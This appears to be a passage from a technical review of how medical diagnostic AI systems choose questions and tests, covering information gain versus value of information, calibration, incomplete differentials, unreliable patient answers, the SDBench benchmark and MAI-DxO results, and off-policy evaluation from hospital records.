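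Another weakness of the formula in *EvoClinician* is that it measures the gain after the answer is known. A "yes" to question B raises the entropy, so the formula would count discovering a probable haemorrhage as a loss of 0.38 bits. In practice, a grader judges more loosely whether the answer reduced uncertainty "in a clinically meaningful way", which may avoid the problem if the grader is good at judging what is meaningful.

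A cruder remedy is a fixed list of questions about dangerous diseases, which the system asks whatever their scores. For the headache patient, the list would include question B, adding one question. It would also protect patients when the system wrongly gives a dangerous disease almost no probability. But long lists cause false alarms. If each of twenty questions has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a patient with none of the diseases has about a one-in-three chance of at least one, and each may lead to a scan. Whoever writes the list still has to weigh missed diseases against unnecessary tests, but only once, not for every patient.

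### Looking only one question ahead

The question that reduces uncertainty most now may not be the best start to a series of questions. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing the next question. Both use a network of probabilities, built by a language model, that links risk factors, diseases and symptoms. In the main system, a second language model uses the network's current probabilities and the conversation to choose the question, with no fixed rule. The alternative version always asks the question with the highest one-step information gain.

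They tested both versions with simulated patients, 882 from DDXPlus and 197 based on the hospital notes of real patients with lung disease. Each score below is an average across cases, where a case counts 1 if the correct diagnosis is first on the system's final list, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

| Language model | DDXPlus: no network | DDXPlus: information gain | DDXPlus: ProbMedTOD | Lung: no network | Lung: information gain | Lung: ProbMedTOD |
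|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano 4B | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Information gain scored lower than ProbMedTOD in six of the eight comparisons and tied in one. In four of them, it also scored lower than using no network. The exception was Nano 4B on DDXPlus, where information gain scored 0.39 and ProbMedTOD 0.31. Nano 4B was the weakest model, so it may have been poor at turning a list of probabilities into a good question. If so, a formula would choose questions better than the model would.

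Saley and colleagues attribute the problem to calculating information gain only one step ahead. They may be right, but the comparison cannot show it, because ProbMedTOD does not calculate several steps ahead either. Unlike a formula, its language model can ask about things missing from the network and disregard probabilities that do not fit the conversation. The network's probabilities were poor enough for this to matter.

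Planning several questions ahead would address this directly. The evidence that it helps when questions are chosen for information gain is weak, since the one-step method in *Project Hermes* did almost as well without it. Planning ahead matters more when questions are chosen for value of information. Suppose there are two new questions about the headache, and patients with a haemorrhage have a 70% chance of answering "yes" to each, while other patients have a 40% chance. One "yes" raises the probability of haemorrhage from 2% to 3.4%, which is below the 4% threshold, so each question on its own has a value of 0. Two "yes" answers raise it to 5.9%, which is above the threshold, so the pair has a value of about 3 units. A system that chose by value and looked only one question ahead would ask neither, while one that chose by information gain would give each a small positive score and might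 well ask both.

Reinforcement learning can also take later questions into account, but not reliably. Murphy and Saenz found that their model learned to ask too few questions.

### Probabilities that are wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the probabilities are right. Saley and colleagues checked their network's probabilities with the Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the probability of the leading diagnosis and the outcome, counted as 1 if that diagnosis was correct and 0 if it was not. A perfect score is 0, and always giving a probability of 50% scores 0.25. The network was so overconfident that it did worse than that, scoring 0.39 on DDXPlus and 0.44 on the lung cases.

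The standard correction, temperature scaling, moves all the probabilities closer together by an amount fitted to past cases. With the setting for DDXPlus, a split of 99% to 1% between two diagnoses becomes about 72% to 28%. Scaling lowered the Brier scores to 0.22 and 0.18. It never changes the order of the diagnoses, but it changes the information gain of each question, so it could change which question comes next. Saley and colleagues tested only its effect on the probabilities, and it is not yet known whether it leads to better questions.

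MedClarify, which chooses questions by a modified form of information gain, was better calibrated than a version of the same system that chose them without a formula. Wong and colleagues report an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 16 percentage points for MedClarify and 37 for the other version. They attribute the difference to MedClarify's Bayesian updating, which would help with any method of choosing questions. A gap of 16 points is still large. It is also an average, and a decision about a scan can depend on whether the probability of one rare disease is 2% or 5%.

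Switching to value of information does not solve this problem. If the system wrongly put the headache patient's chance of haemorrhage at 0.2% instead of 2%, the calculated value of question B would fall from 15.6 units to 0.9. If the system counted the patient's time and patience as a loss of 1 unit per question, it would not ask question B.

ACTMED argues that entropy can favour tests that confirm a confident error, and this argument has some merit when a language model's probabilities contradict each other. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a disease at 10%, then at 2% after every result it generates for a test. The test is useless because the estimate is the same whatever the result. But entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.14 bits, so the test scores 0.33 and may rank above one that would have revealed the disease. KL divergence gives the useless test 0.07, which is closer to the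 correct score of 0.

In ACTMED's tests with GPT-4o, using KL divergence instead of entropy raised accuracy from 77.0% to 83.9% for hepatitis, but only from 67.3% to 68.2% for diabetes. A more direct fix would be to correct the probabilities by averaging the posteriors from the invented results, then measuring the reduction in entropy from that average instead of from the model's separate first estimate. In the example, every posterior is 2%, so the average is also 2% and the test scores 0. This removes the false gain, although the 2% may itself be wrong.

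### A diagnosis missing from the list

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If the true diagnosis is not on the program's list, no answer can add it, and a question that would reveal it may appear useless. For example, a patient's cough may come from an ACE inhibitor when the program's list contains only bronchitis, pneumonia and tuberculosis. Patients with any of those three are about equally likely to have started a new blood-pressure drug, so a question about new medicines has almost no expected information gain. The program instead asks questions that separate the three wrong diagnoses, and its entropy falls.

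Saley and colleagues measured how much a missing diagnosis matters. With Qwen3 4B on DDXPlus, the network's final list contained the true diagnosis in 71% of cases. In those cases, using the network raised the ranking score by 0.21 compared with the language model alone. In the other 29%, it lowered the score by 0.17. For the much stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score rose by 0.05 when the diagnosis was on the list and fell by 0.23 when it was not, leaving it slightly lower overall. Some of these losses may come from conversations that went badly for other reasons, since the researchers could sort the cases only after the conversations ended. Still, the results suggest that stronger language models gain less from a good list but are harmed just as much by a bad one.

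One remedy is to add an "other" entry to the differential. If "other" starts at 5% and the patient has a finding that occurs in 1% of patients with any listed disease but in 20% of patients with something else, the probability of "other" rises to 51%, a clear warning that the list is incomplete. The 20% is difficult to obtain because someone has to estimate how common each finding is among patients with unknown diseases. If these estimates are too low, the warning never appears. The entry also doesn't indicate what the missing disease is, so the system needs another way to choose its next question.

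MedClarify has two ways to pick up a diagnosis it first missed. It writes a new list of diagnoses in each round, and it considers an exploratory question. In one example, the system first suspected a digestive disease, then asked a question whose answer pointed to pregnancy. But it asks the exploratory question only if that question scores highest, and the predictions behind the score may also leave out a disease that the model has not thought of.

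### When the patient's answer is wrong

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people who give a health chatbot too little information. It asks the person questions, then passes a fuller description to the chatbot.

1. A language model picks out the symptoms in the person's message, and the system looks them up in a database that links diagnoses to symptoms.
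2. The system retrieves up to eight diagnoses that fit and gives them equal weight.
3. It asks about the symptom with the highest expected information gain. Because the weights are equal and each answer either fits a diagnosis or does not, this is the symptom that divides the list most evenly.
4. A "yes" strikes out every diagnosis without a link to that symptom, and a "no" strikes out every diagnosis with one.
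5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 until one diagnosis is left, no question can divide the list further, or it has asked five questions.

Choosing questions for expected information gain is efficient when the answers are reliable, since three well-chosen questions can reduce eight diagnoses to one. Abbasian and colleagues tested the method on 1,034 synthetic cases with about half of the symptoms hidden. Five chatbots put the correct diagnosis first in 58 to 71% of cases with the extra information, and in at most 11% without it. That comparison makes the system look better than it is, because an answer counted only if it exactly matched the recorded name of the diagnosis, and answering "viral sinusitis" in every case would have scored 29%.

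The simulated patients in this test always answered according to their full record, but Abbasian and colleagues acknowledge that real users may misunderstand a question or be unsure of the answer. In this design, a wrong answer permanently removes the right diagnosis from the list if the correct answer would have kept it there. If, for illustration, one answer in ten were wrong, the right diagnosis would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of remaining on the list after five questions, though many conversations would need fewer. The chatbot also sees the questions and answers, so it might recover a diagnosis that the list has lost.

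A truthful answer can cause the same problem. In the headache example, 15% of patients with a haemorrhage would correctly say that the pain did not peak within a minute. A system that eliminated diagnoses based on such answers would rule out haemorrhage for all of them.

The list can therefore shrink to a single wrong diagnosis, with an entropy of zero. Language models can also be consistently wrong. When Abbasian and colleagues gave several models the same incomplete description of a viral throat infection 500 times, some replied "acute tonsillitis" every time, giving them zero entropy and zero accuracy.

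The obvious fix is to update probabilities, so that an answer can make a diagnosis less likely without eliminating it. If one answer in ten is wrong, whether the true answer is yes or no, a "yes" to question B raises the probability of haemorrhage to 12% instead of 49%, and a "no" lowers it to 0.5% instead of 0.3%. After a "yes", the probability is still above the 4% threshold for a scan. The question's value falls from 15.6 to 10.5 units, but it is still well worth asking. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a patient who has misunderstood the word "peak" may give the same wrong answer when the system asks again in similar words.

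Probabilities help only if they allow enough for mistaken answers. Saley and colleagues' network assigns a probability of 0.001 to a symptom that has no link to the patient's disease. A mistaken "yes" to such a symptom therefore multiplies the true disease's weight by 0.001, which almost rules it out. When the simulated patients sometimes guessed or expressed uncertainty, the network's benefit to Qwen3 4B on DDXPlus shrank from 0.10 to 0.02. On another set of cases, of abdominal disease, the network made four of six language models less accurate.

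Systems also need a way to record "don't know". Vera Zúñiga reran the clinical scores with a simulated clinician who could not answer 10% of the questions and answered another 5% wrongly. The accuracy of the rule that asks only what matters fell from 99.4% to 87.0%, mainly because it assigned no category when the deciding answer was missing. When it did assign one, it was right about 97% of the time. Treating every missing finding as normal gave about the same overall accuracy, 88.0%, but put 8.4% of patients in too low a risk category. The rule that asks only what matters made this error for 0.3% of patients, counting each undecided patient at the highest risk still possible.

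### Who decides how bad each outcome is?

Weighting questions by harm requires someone to put numbers on harm. Information gain doesn't, which is the main reason to keep it. According to *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026), Lindley did not originally propose information gain as a measure of how useful an experiment's results would be in a decision. The paper also points out that anyone who weighs the value of a conclusion against the cost of reaching it must express both in the same units, such as dollars. For the headache patient, this means deciding how many unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed haemorrhage. A patient who has lost a relative to a haemorrhage and a hospital with a long queue for its scanner are unlikely to agree on that number. Researchers have not settled the matter either. Li and colleagues took severity levels from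 DDXPlus but chose how much weight to give them.

Often, though, people can disagree about the figures and still choose the same question. Question B has a positive value, higher than question A's, for anyone who thinks a missed haemorrhage is between 2 and about 320 times as bad as a scan. Outside that range, neither question would change the decision. Disagreement does affect whether question A is worth asking, because its value is 0 at the example's ratio of 25 and about 5 units at a ratio of 50. Heckerman and colleagues' informal check of the preferences in Pathfinder gave a similar result. A rough range may therefore be enough for choosing questions, even where it would be too vague for choosing a treatment.

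Information gain is easier to justify at the start of a consultation, when there may be dozens of possible diseases and nobody can list every decision that might follow or the harm from each. There is also some evidence that it works better than no method. With its modified version of information gain, MedClarify gave the correct diagnosis in 5.7 percentage points more cases than it did when it chose questions without a formula. But that test gave every correct diagnosis equal weight, and Wong and colleagues say that they did not evaluate the safety or consequences of the questions. Leaving out figures for harm still affects which question a system chooses, and in the headache example it leads the system to ask about sensitivity to light while leaving a possible haemorrhage unexamined.

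A system could use information gain to narrow down the diagnosis and separately check for any dangerous disease whose probability is still above an agreed threshold. Clinicians have already agreed on thresholds, but only for some complaints. The categories in HEART and similar scores reflect earlier judgements about how much risk is acceptable, so Vera Zúñiga's program doesn't need anyone to put a number on the harm of a missed heart attack. However, these scores depend on findings that the record may not contain. Of 584 published case reports that Vera Zúñiga examined, 52% had enough information to settle the patient's risk category. For HEART the figure was 13%, so in most of those cases a clinician would still have had to ask for more information.

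## How well do these systems do on simulated cases?

The experiments described so far mostly used patients with a short list of possible diseases or tests. In the harder Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), the system gets no list of diseases and can ask any question or order any test. Microsoft AI introduced SDBench and MAI-DxO, its simulated panel of doctors, in a 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Newer results for MAI-DxO appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026.

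### How SDBench works

The benchmark uses 304 consecutive case reports that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects such cases for their difficulty and teaching value. A physician or AI system first sees a summary of two or three sentences. One summary describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, respiratory failure, lung opacities on imaging, and red cells making up 56.9% of his blood volume. The participant can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

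A language model called the gatekeeper answers the requests. It has the full case report, including the diagnosis, but reveals a finding only to a participant who asks for it specifically. For example, a participant has to order a complete blood count, because a request for "blood work" is too vague. The gatekeeper does not interpret results or give hints.

Participants often request tests that the patient's real doctors never ordered, or whose results the report leaves out. In pilot studies, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to these requests. The researchers noticed that participants could tell from this reply that they had departed from the published case, which discouraged other sensible ways of investigating it. The gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case, with no sign that it is invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, both real and invented, for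 hints and other inappropriate answers. They flagged eight, and agreed after discussion that none had revealed the diagnosis.

Another language model, the judge, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the diagnosis may miss a detail but treatment would stay largely the same. In the preprint, the judge and the best-scoring version of MAI-DxO both ran on OpenAI's o3, and a model might give higher grades to answers that resemble its own. Physicians at Microsoft independently graded 112 of the diagnoses. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

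SDBench also estimates what each work-up would cost. A language model translates the tests into US billing codes, and the prices come from a large American health system's 2023 list. Each physician visit adds $300. A visit covers any number of questions in a row, and ordering a test ends it. Ten questions in a row cost $300, but a participant who orders a blood test after the fifth and then asks the rest pays for two visits as well as the test. This rewards taking a thorough history before ordering anything, which is usually good practice, but it also makes a single follow-up question about a surprising result cost as much as a full history.

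### How MAI-DxO's panel reaches a decision

One language model plays all five members of the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and revises it after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis, points out evidence that does not fit it, and proposes tests that could disprove it.
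- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would provide the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to find much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel members debate and then agree to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. They stop when their certainty reaches a threshold. In one version of the system, a separate budget tracker estimates the price of the tests the panel requests, and the panel can cancel them. In another, several panels work on the same case independently, and a further panel picks the best of their diagnoses. That version's cost includes every test that any panel ordered, counting duplicates once.

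Three diagnoses is a short list for cases this unusual, and tests that separate the three may reveal nothing about a fourth. Dr. Challenger offers some protection against this. In cases where MAI-DxO and o3 on its own disagreed, the researchers found that MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 seemed to stick to its first impression.

In one simulated case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suggested a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG among other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the first round, MAI-DxO's panel raised the possibility that the patient had swallowed something in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported the answer, and the work-up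 cost $795. The case illustrates how much a well-chosen question can save, but the researchers picked it for that purpose.

### The results

Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 journal cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. Microsoft announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

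Much of the lead over the physicians comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short, basic instruction scored 78.9% on the journal cases. Adding the panel raised the score by about four percentage points, or roughly 13 of the 304 cases, and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 per case. The table takes these figures from UA.News, the GPT-5.5 figures from Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, and the older results from the preprint.

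| Year | Model and set-up | Accuracy on journal cases | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | o3, MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| 2025 | o3, MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | o3, several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | about $8,400 |
| 2026 | GPT-5, MAI-DxO | about 83% | about $5,400 |
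| 2026 | GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | slightly more than with MAI-DxO |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5, MAI-DxO | almost 87% | slightly less than alone |
| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 46.4% | – |
| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MAI-DxO | almost 69% | – |

GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but did worse alone, and the panel raised its accuracy by about 15 points. It spent slightly more alone than with the panel, so the problem can't simply have been ordering too few tests. Either the panel chose better questions and tests for about the same money, or the debate helped the model interpret the results. The scores don't show which, because accuracy on SDBench depends on both collecting the right evidence and interpreting it correctly.

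In the 2025 results, removing the budget from MAI-DxO raised accuracy by 2 percentage points and nearly doubled the cost, which is about $117,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. That might be worth paying if the extra diagnoses were treatable cancers, but not if they changed nothing for the patient, and SDBench doesn't distinguish between the two because it counts all correct diagnoses equally.

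IBTimes UK also reports Microsoft's statement that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a half and a third as much as the physicians'. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If the statement referred to GPT-5 with MAI-DxO, at about $5,400 per case, the physicians would have spent between $11,000 and $16,000. In the preprint, they spent $2,963, less than MAI-DxO did without a budget. Microsoft may have been referring to a cheaper version of the system, or the physicians in the newer study may have ordered many more tests. Either way, the costs are estimates for simulated work-ups, not actual hospital savings.

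The panel made almost no difference in the emergency cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, at similar cost, and GPT-5 improved only minimally. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft replied that gains shrink as a system approaches the highest possible score, and that MAI-DxO is designed to improve accuracy and cost together. The second point doesn't explain much here, since the costs hardly changed either.

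Microsoft's check of the emergency cases gives some support to the first point. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. If the unreviewed cases contained errors at the same rate, even a perfect system would disagree with the recorded diagnosis in about 14 to 18% of the evaluation cases, and could score only 82 to 86%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been close to that limit. But the reviewed cases may not have been typical, and some corrections may have been too small to affect the grade. Whatever the reason, the evidence that a panel chooses better next steps than a strong model alone comes from rare and puzzling cases, not from more ordinary ones.

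### Were the physicians given a fair chance?

In the 2025 study, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 most recent journal cases. They communicated by text chat with the same gatekeeper the AI systems used. On average, they asked 6.6 questions, ordered 7.2 tests and spent 11.8 minutes per case. They were right 19.9% of the time, and the best physician was right 41% of the time.

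The researchers barred these physicians from using search engines, language models or other online sources, to stop them from finding the published cases or getting diagnostic hints from the AI summaries that some search engines show. The researchers acknowledged that doctors in practice can look things up and ask colleagues. The physicians had no time limit, but they were asked to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to settle for a plausible answer.

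Physicians in the 2026 study could use textbooks and the internet, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Their accuracy of 36.1% was well above the earlier 19.9%, but the reference materials may not explain the whole difference because the two studies gave physicians different sets of cases. King and Nori (2025) put MAI-DxO's accuracy at more than four times that of the physicians in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. When physicians could use reference materials, the ratio was 2.3.

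All the physicians in both comparisons were generalists. In the 2025 comparison, 17 of the 21 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. Patients like those in the journal usually end up seeing specialists or a whole team. In practice, a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer rightly refers the patient, but a referral earns no credit on SDBench.

In the preprint, the researchers respond partly by asking whether a system with the knowledge of many specialties should be compared with one physician or with a hospital team. They argue that nobody could expect a single doctor to master all these cases, and they see the greatest benefit in remote and poorly equipped places. A generalist may be the right comparison there, because no specialist is available. But SDBench lets participants order any test, and a clinic without a specialist often has no MRI scanner.

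The newest 56 cases also provided a test for memorisation. The developers did not use them while designing MAI-DxO, and most were published after the 2025 models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its 2025 scores. The test is weaker for GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026, after the journal had published every case. Still, GPT-5.5 scored 72% on its own, and a model that had memorised the cases should have scored higher.

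### What a simulated patient leaves out

Every patient in the journal cases is ill, and every case ends with a diagnosis. According to the preprint, SDBench therefore cannot measure false positives, and it is unknown whether MAI-DxO's advantage carries over to everyday complaints. This matters a lot for a system that recommends tests, because a positive result is less likely to be right when the disease is rare. Suppose a test finds 90% of patients with a certain cancer and gives a false alarm in 10% of the rest. If half of the patients tested have the cancer, 90% of positive results are right. In a clinic where one patient in 100 has it, only about 8% are. A policy that does well on rare diseases by ordering the test freely would send many healthy people for biopsies, and SDBench could not reveal this because it includes no healthy people.

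The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they also leave out most of the patients who turn out to be fine. Libnanews describes a collection of 488 patients who were admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. The published evaluation used 325 of them, and the other 163 were for development. Each case needed an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and the collection excluded patients who went directly to intensive care. It also doesn't include, for example, patients with chest pain who went home the same evening with no clear explanation, although deciding whether to test such patients further is much of an emergency department's work.

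Invented findings may also make tests look more reliable than they are. Suppose a scan detects a disease in 70% of patients who have it. If a participant orders that scan for a patient who had the disease but was never scanned, the most likely result is positive. A gatekeeper that always returns the most likely result would never produce the 30% of results that are falsely negative. It would also rarely produce the harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests. An unnecessary scan on SDBench would then cost money but seldom mislead anyone, which favours systems that order a lot of tests. The physicians reviewed the 508 replies for leaks and hints, but that review could not show whether false results occurred as often as they do in hospitals.

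The researchers had a good reason to invent findings, because answering "Not Available" when a result is missing from the record favours systems that order the same tests as the original doctors. The same problem limited LA-CDM's training on past records. Inventing findings also distorts the evaluation, but in a different direction.

The gatekeeper is easier to question than most real patients. It describes symptoms in clinical language, much as a medical record would, and never forgets, misunderstands the question or declines a test. The hand sanitizer case depended on an honest answer to an embarrassing question. A real patient in alcohol withdrawal might well have denied it, leaving the panel to decide whether to believe the denial. Unreliable answers could matter here, because they removed most of the benefit that one model got from Saley and colleagues' network.

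Finally, SDBench uses price as a stand-in for everything that makes a test undesirable. The preprint argues that price often reflects practical limits such as invasiveness and delay, and that imperfect estimates still allow fair comparisons because they are the same for every participant. The second argument fails when the cheaper test is the more harmful one. On the hospital price list that LA-CDM used, an MRI scan cost nearly four times as much as a CT scan, but only the CT scan exposes the patient to ionising radiation. A panel member whose job is to save money would prefer the CT scan whenever both could answer the question. The preprint also says that a practical system would have to consider risk, discomfort, waiting times and test availability.

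### What MedClarify's and ACTMED's scores add

Wong and colleagues compared MedClarify with a version that chose its questions without a formula. This comes closer to testing the questions themselves than SDBench does, because SDBench doesn't compare ways of scoring questions. Some of the 5.7-point gain in accuracy may still have come from MedClarify's Bayesian updating, which could improve the final diagnosis even if the questions stayed the same.

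ACTMED had an easier task than MAI-DxO in one respect, because it considered one disease at a time and chose from a fixed list of laboratory tests. Using GPT-4o, it classified 83.9% of patients correctly for hepatitis and 68.2% for diabetes. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues asked five evaluators to review 450 of its testing decisions. The evaluators judged 94.5% of them reasonable.

This is encouraging, but a clinician may call a choice reasonable and still choose something else. In the hepatitis example, ACTMED ranked the liver enzyme AST first, then bilirubin, then ALT. If clinicians considered all three tests equally reasonable and picked one at random, they would pick the system's first choice only a third of the time, even though they approved of every recommendation. Evaluators reviewing a case also don't face practical constraints, such as a patient who wants to go home or a laboratory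 that has closed for the night.

"Reasonable" is also a low standard for a choice of test. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* criticises o3 because it tended to order tests that were "reasonable" given its current list of diagnoses but did not reduce uncertainty the most per dollar. Reviewers who look at each decision separately could rate such a system highly even if it ran up a bill of $7,850.

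Small error rates add up over a work-up. If 5.5% of decisions are unreasonable and the errors are independent, about a quarter of work-ups with five tests contain at least one unreasonable decision that a clinician ought to override. Evaluators who were looking for mistakes found about 25, but a busy clinician might miss some of these or reject reasonable decisions too.

None of these scores measures how well the systems perform when a physician can overrule them. In the SDBench comparisons, physicians and MAI-DxO solved the cases separately, and the physicians never saw what MAI-DxO would have asked. MAI-DxO's 83.2% is therefore its accuracy when it makes every choice itself. If a physician overrode one recommendation in ten, independently of the others, 57% of eight-step work-ups would depart from the system's choices at least once. MAI-DxO would then be working with evidence it had not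 chosen, and its accuracy could rise or fall depending on whether the physician had a good reason to overrule it.

Researchers could fairly easily use SDBench to test whether physicians' overrides help on difficult simulated cases, because the gatekeeper can answer whatever a physician asks instead of following the recommendation. One group of physicians could work alone, another could see each recommendation and accept or replace it, and the system could work through the same cases without them. However, physicians who know that no patient is at risk may overrule a machine more freely than they would in a clinic.

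## Can past records predict how a policy will do once clinicians can overrule it?

SDBench can return a result for any test, because its gatekeeper generates the results that the published case lacks. A hospital's past records describe real patients, including ones who turned out to be healthy, but they contain results only for tests that someone ordered. To judge a new policy on those patients, researchers have to estimate the missing results. If clinicians can overrule the policy, researchers also have to estimate when clinicians would overrule it and what they would do instead.

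### Results that nobody has

In an invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who had the same complaint. The notes of 300 of them mention a finding that makes a certain disease more likely. Doctors tested 150 of these patients for the disease, but only 50 of the other 700. The test is always right.

| Group | Patients | Tested | Positive | Positive share of those tested | Patients each tested patient stands for | Estimated cases |
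|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 300 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 2 | 60 |
| Others | 700 | 50 | 1 | 2% | 14 | 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 31 | 15.5% | – | 74 |

Suppose a new policy would test everyone. Its yield is the share of those tests that would find the disease. The doctors' own yield was 31 out of 200, or 15.5%, which is far too high an estimate for the new policy because the doctors mostly tested suspicious patients. Reweighting corrects for this by using the tested patients in each group to represent everyone in that group. That gives an estimated 60 cases among the suspicious patients and 14 among the others, for a yield of 74 out of 1,000, or 7.4%.

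The estimate depends heavily on very few patients. The one positive result among the others counts as 14 cases. The estimate would be 6.0% if that patient had tested negative, and 8.8% if there had been a second positive result. More records would solve this problem.

More records would not help if the doctors acted on something they didn't write down. Perhaps they tested the patients who looked ill but didn't record how patients looked. The untested patients would then be healthier than the tested ones in the same group. If only 6 of the 150 untested suspicious patients and 2 of the 650 untested others had the disease, the true total would be 39 cases, or 3.9%. Reweighting would still give 7.4%, even with a million patients. Reweighting could also give too low a figure, for example if doctors treated the sickest patients at once without testing them. We can't tell from the records alone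 which of these happened.

### What has to be true of the records

*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) works out when records can be used to answer such questions for a policy with many steps. In its example, a doctor orders a troponin test for a patient with chest pain, then a coronary angiogram (an invasive X-ray of the heart's arteries), and then decides whether the patient is having a heart attack. Each test carries a penalty, which can include harm to the patient, as does a wrong diagnosis. The aim is to estimate what these penalties would average if a new policy chose the tests.

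Their framework examines three assumptions:

- No direct effect: testing does not change the patient's underlying condition or the values that later tests would show. A blood test usually satisfies this, but an angiogram can cause bleeding or infection.
- No unobserved confounding: the doctors' decisions to test depended only on what is in the records. The doctors who tested patients for looking ill broke this assumption.
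- Positivity: for every situation in which the policy would order a test, doctors sometimes ordered it in similar situations. If they had tested none of the 700 other patients, no weight could make up for the missing results.

If testing does affect patients, von Kleist and colleagues show that researchers can still use standard methods for judging one policy on data collected under another, as long as the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. If some of those findings are missing for some patients, methods for missing data can still work, as long as testing has no direct effect on patients and enough patients of every kind had every test. These methods don't help with influences that nobody ever recorded, such as a patient's appearance. If testing directly affects patients and the records also lack something that influenced the doctors, researchers cannot use the records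 to estimate how the policy would do.

The framework also assumes that the records contain every patient's true diagnosis, which is a strong assumption for records used to judge diagnostic tests. If a patient with tuberculosis never had the sputum test, the recorded diagnosis may be pneumonia, and the evaluation would then count a policy that would have found the tuberculosis as wrong. Von Kleist and colleagues also assume that testing one patient does not affect another, which may not hold if a new policy sends twice as many people to the same scanner.

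### Weighting, predicting, or both

Inverse probability weighting extends the reweighting in the example to several steps. Each past patient gets a weight:

w = product over all steps of π(choice | findings so far) / d(choice | findings so far)

Here π is the probability that the new policy would make the doctor's choice, and d is the probability that doctors made that choice for such a patient. A statistical model estimates d from the records. The method then averages w × C over all patients, where C is the outcome of interest, such as the cost of a wrong diagnosis. In the example, C is 1 for a positive test and 0 otherwise. The new policy always tests, so w is 1 / 0.5 = 2 for a tested suspicious patient, 1 / (50/700) = 14 for a tested patient in the other group, and 0 for anyone the doctors didn't test.

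The weights grow quickly as the number of steps increases. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each of five steps, only one record in 32 would match it at every step, and that record would count 32 times.

The direct method predicts outcomes instead of reweighting them. A model learns Q(h, a), the expected outcome for a patient with findings h if the next test is a and the policy makes every later choice. It works backwards from the diagnosis, because the worth of an early test depends on what the policy will do with the result:

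V(h) = sum over tests a of π(a | h) × Q(h, a)

Q(h, a) = sum over results x of P(x | h, a) × V(h with x added)

The estimate is the average of V over all patients before any test. In the example, the model would predict a positive result for 20% of suspicious patients and 2% of the others, so the estimate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%, the same as before. The two methods give the same result here because there are only one test and two kinds of patient. With dozens of findings, the model has to extrapolate to combinations that rarely appear in the records.

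A doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. It starts with the direct method's prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model made on real patients:

estimate = average of [V at the start + sum over steps of w × (V after the step − Q before it)]

In this formula, w covers the steps so far, and the real outcome C replaces V after the last step. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 5% of the other patients would test positive. The direct method would then give 9.5%, or 95 cases. Among the 50 other patients whom doctors tested, the model predicted 2.5 positive results, but there was only 1. Multiplying this error of −1.5 by 14 gives −21, which lowers the total from 95 cases to 74, so the estimate is 7.4% again. If instead the model's predictions are right and the weights are wrong, the errors average out to zero, so the weights don't bias the estimate. The estimator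 therefore still works if either the model or the weights are wrong, but not if both are.

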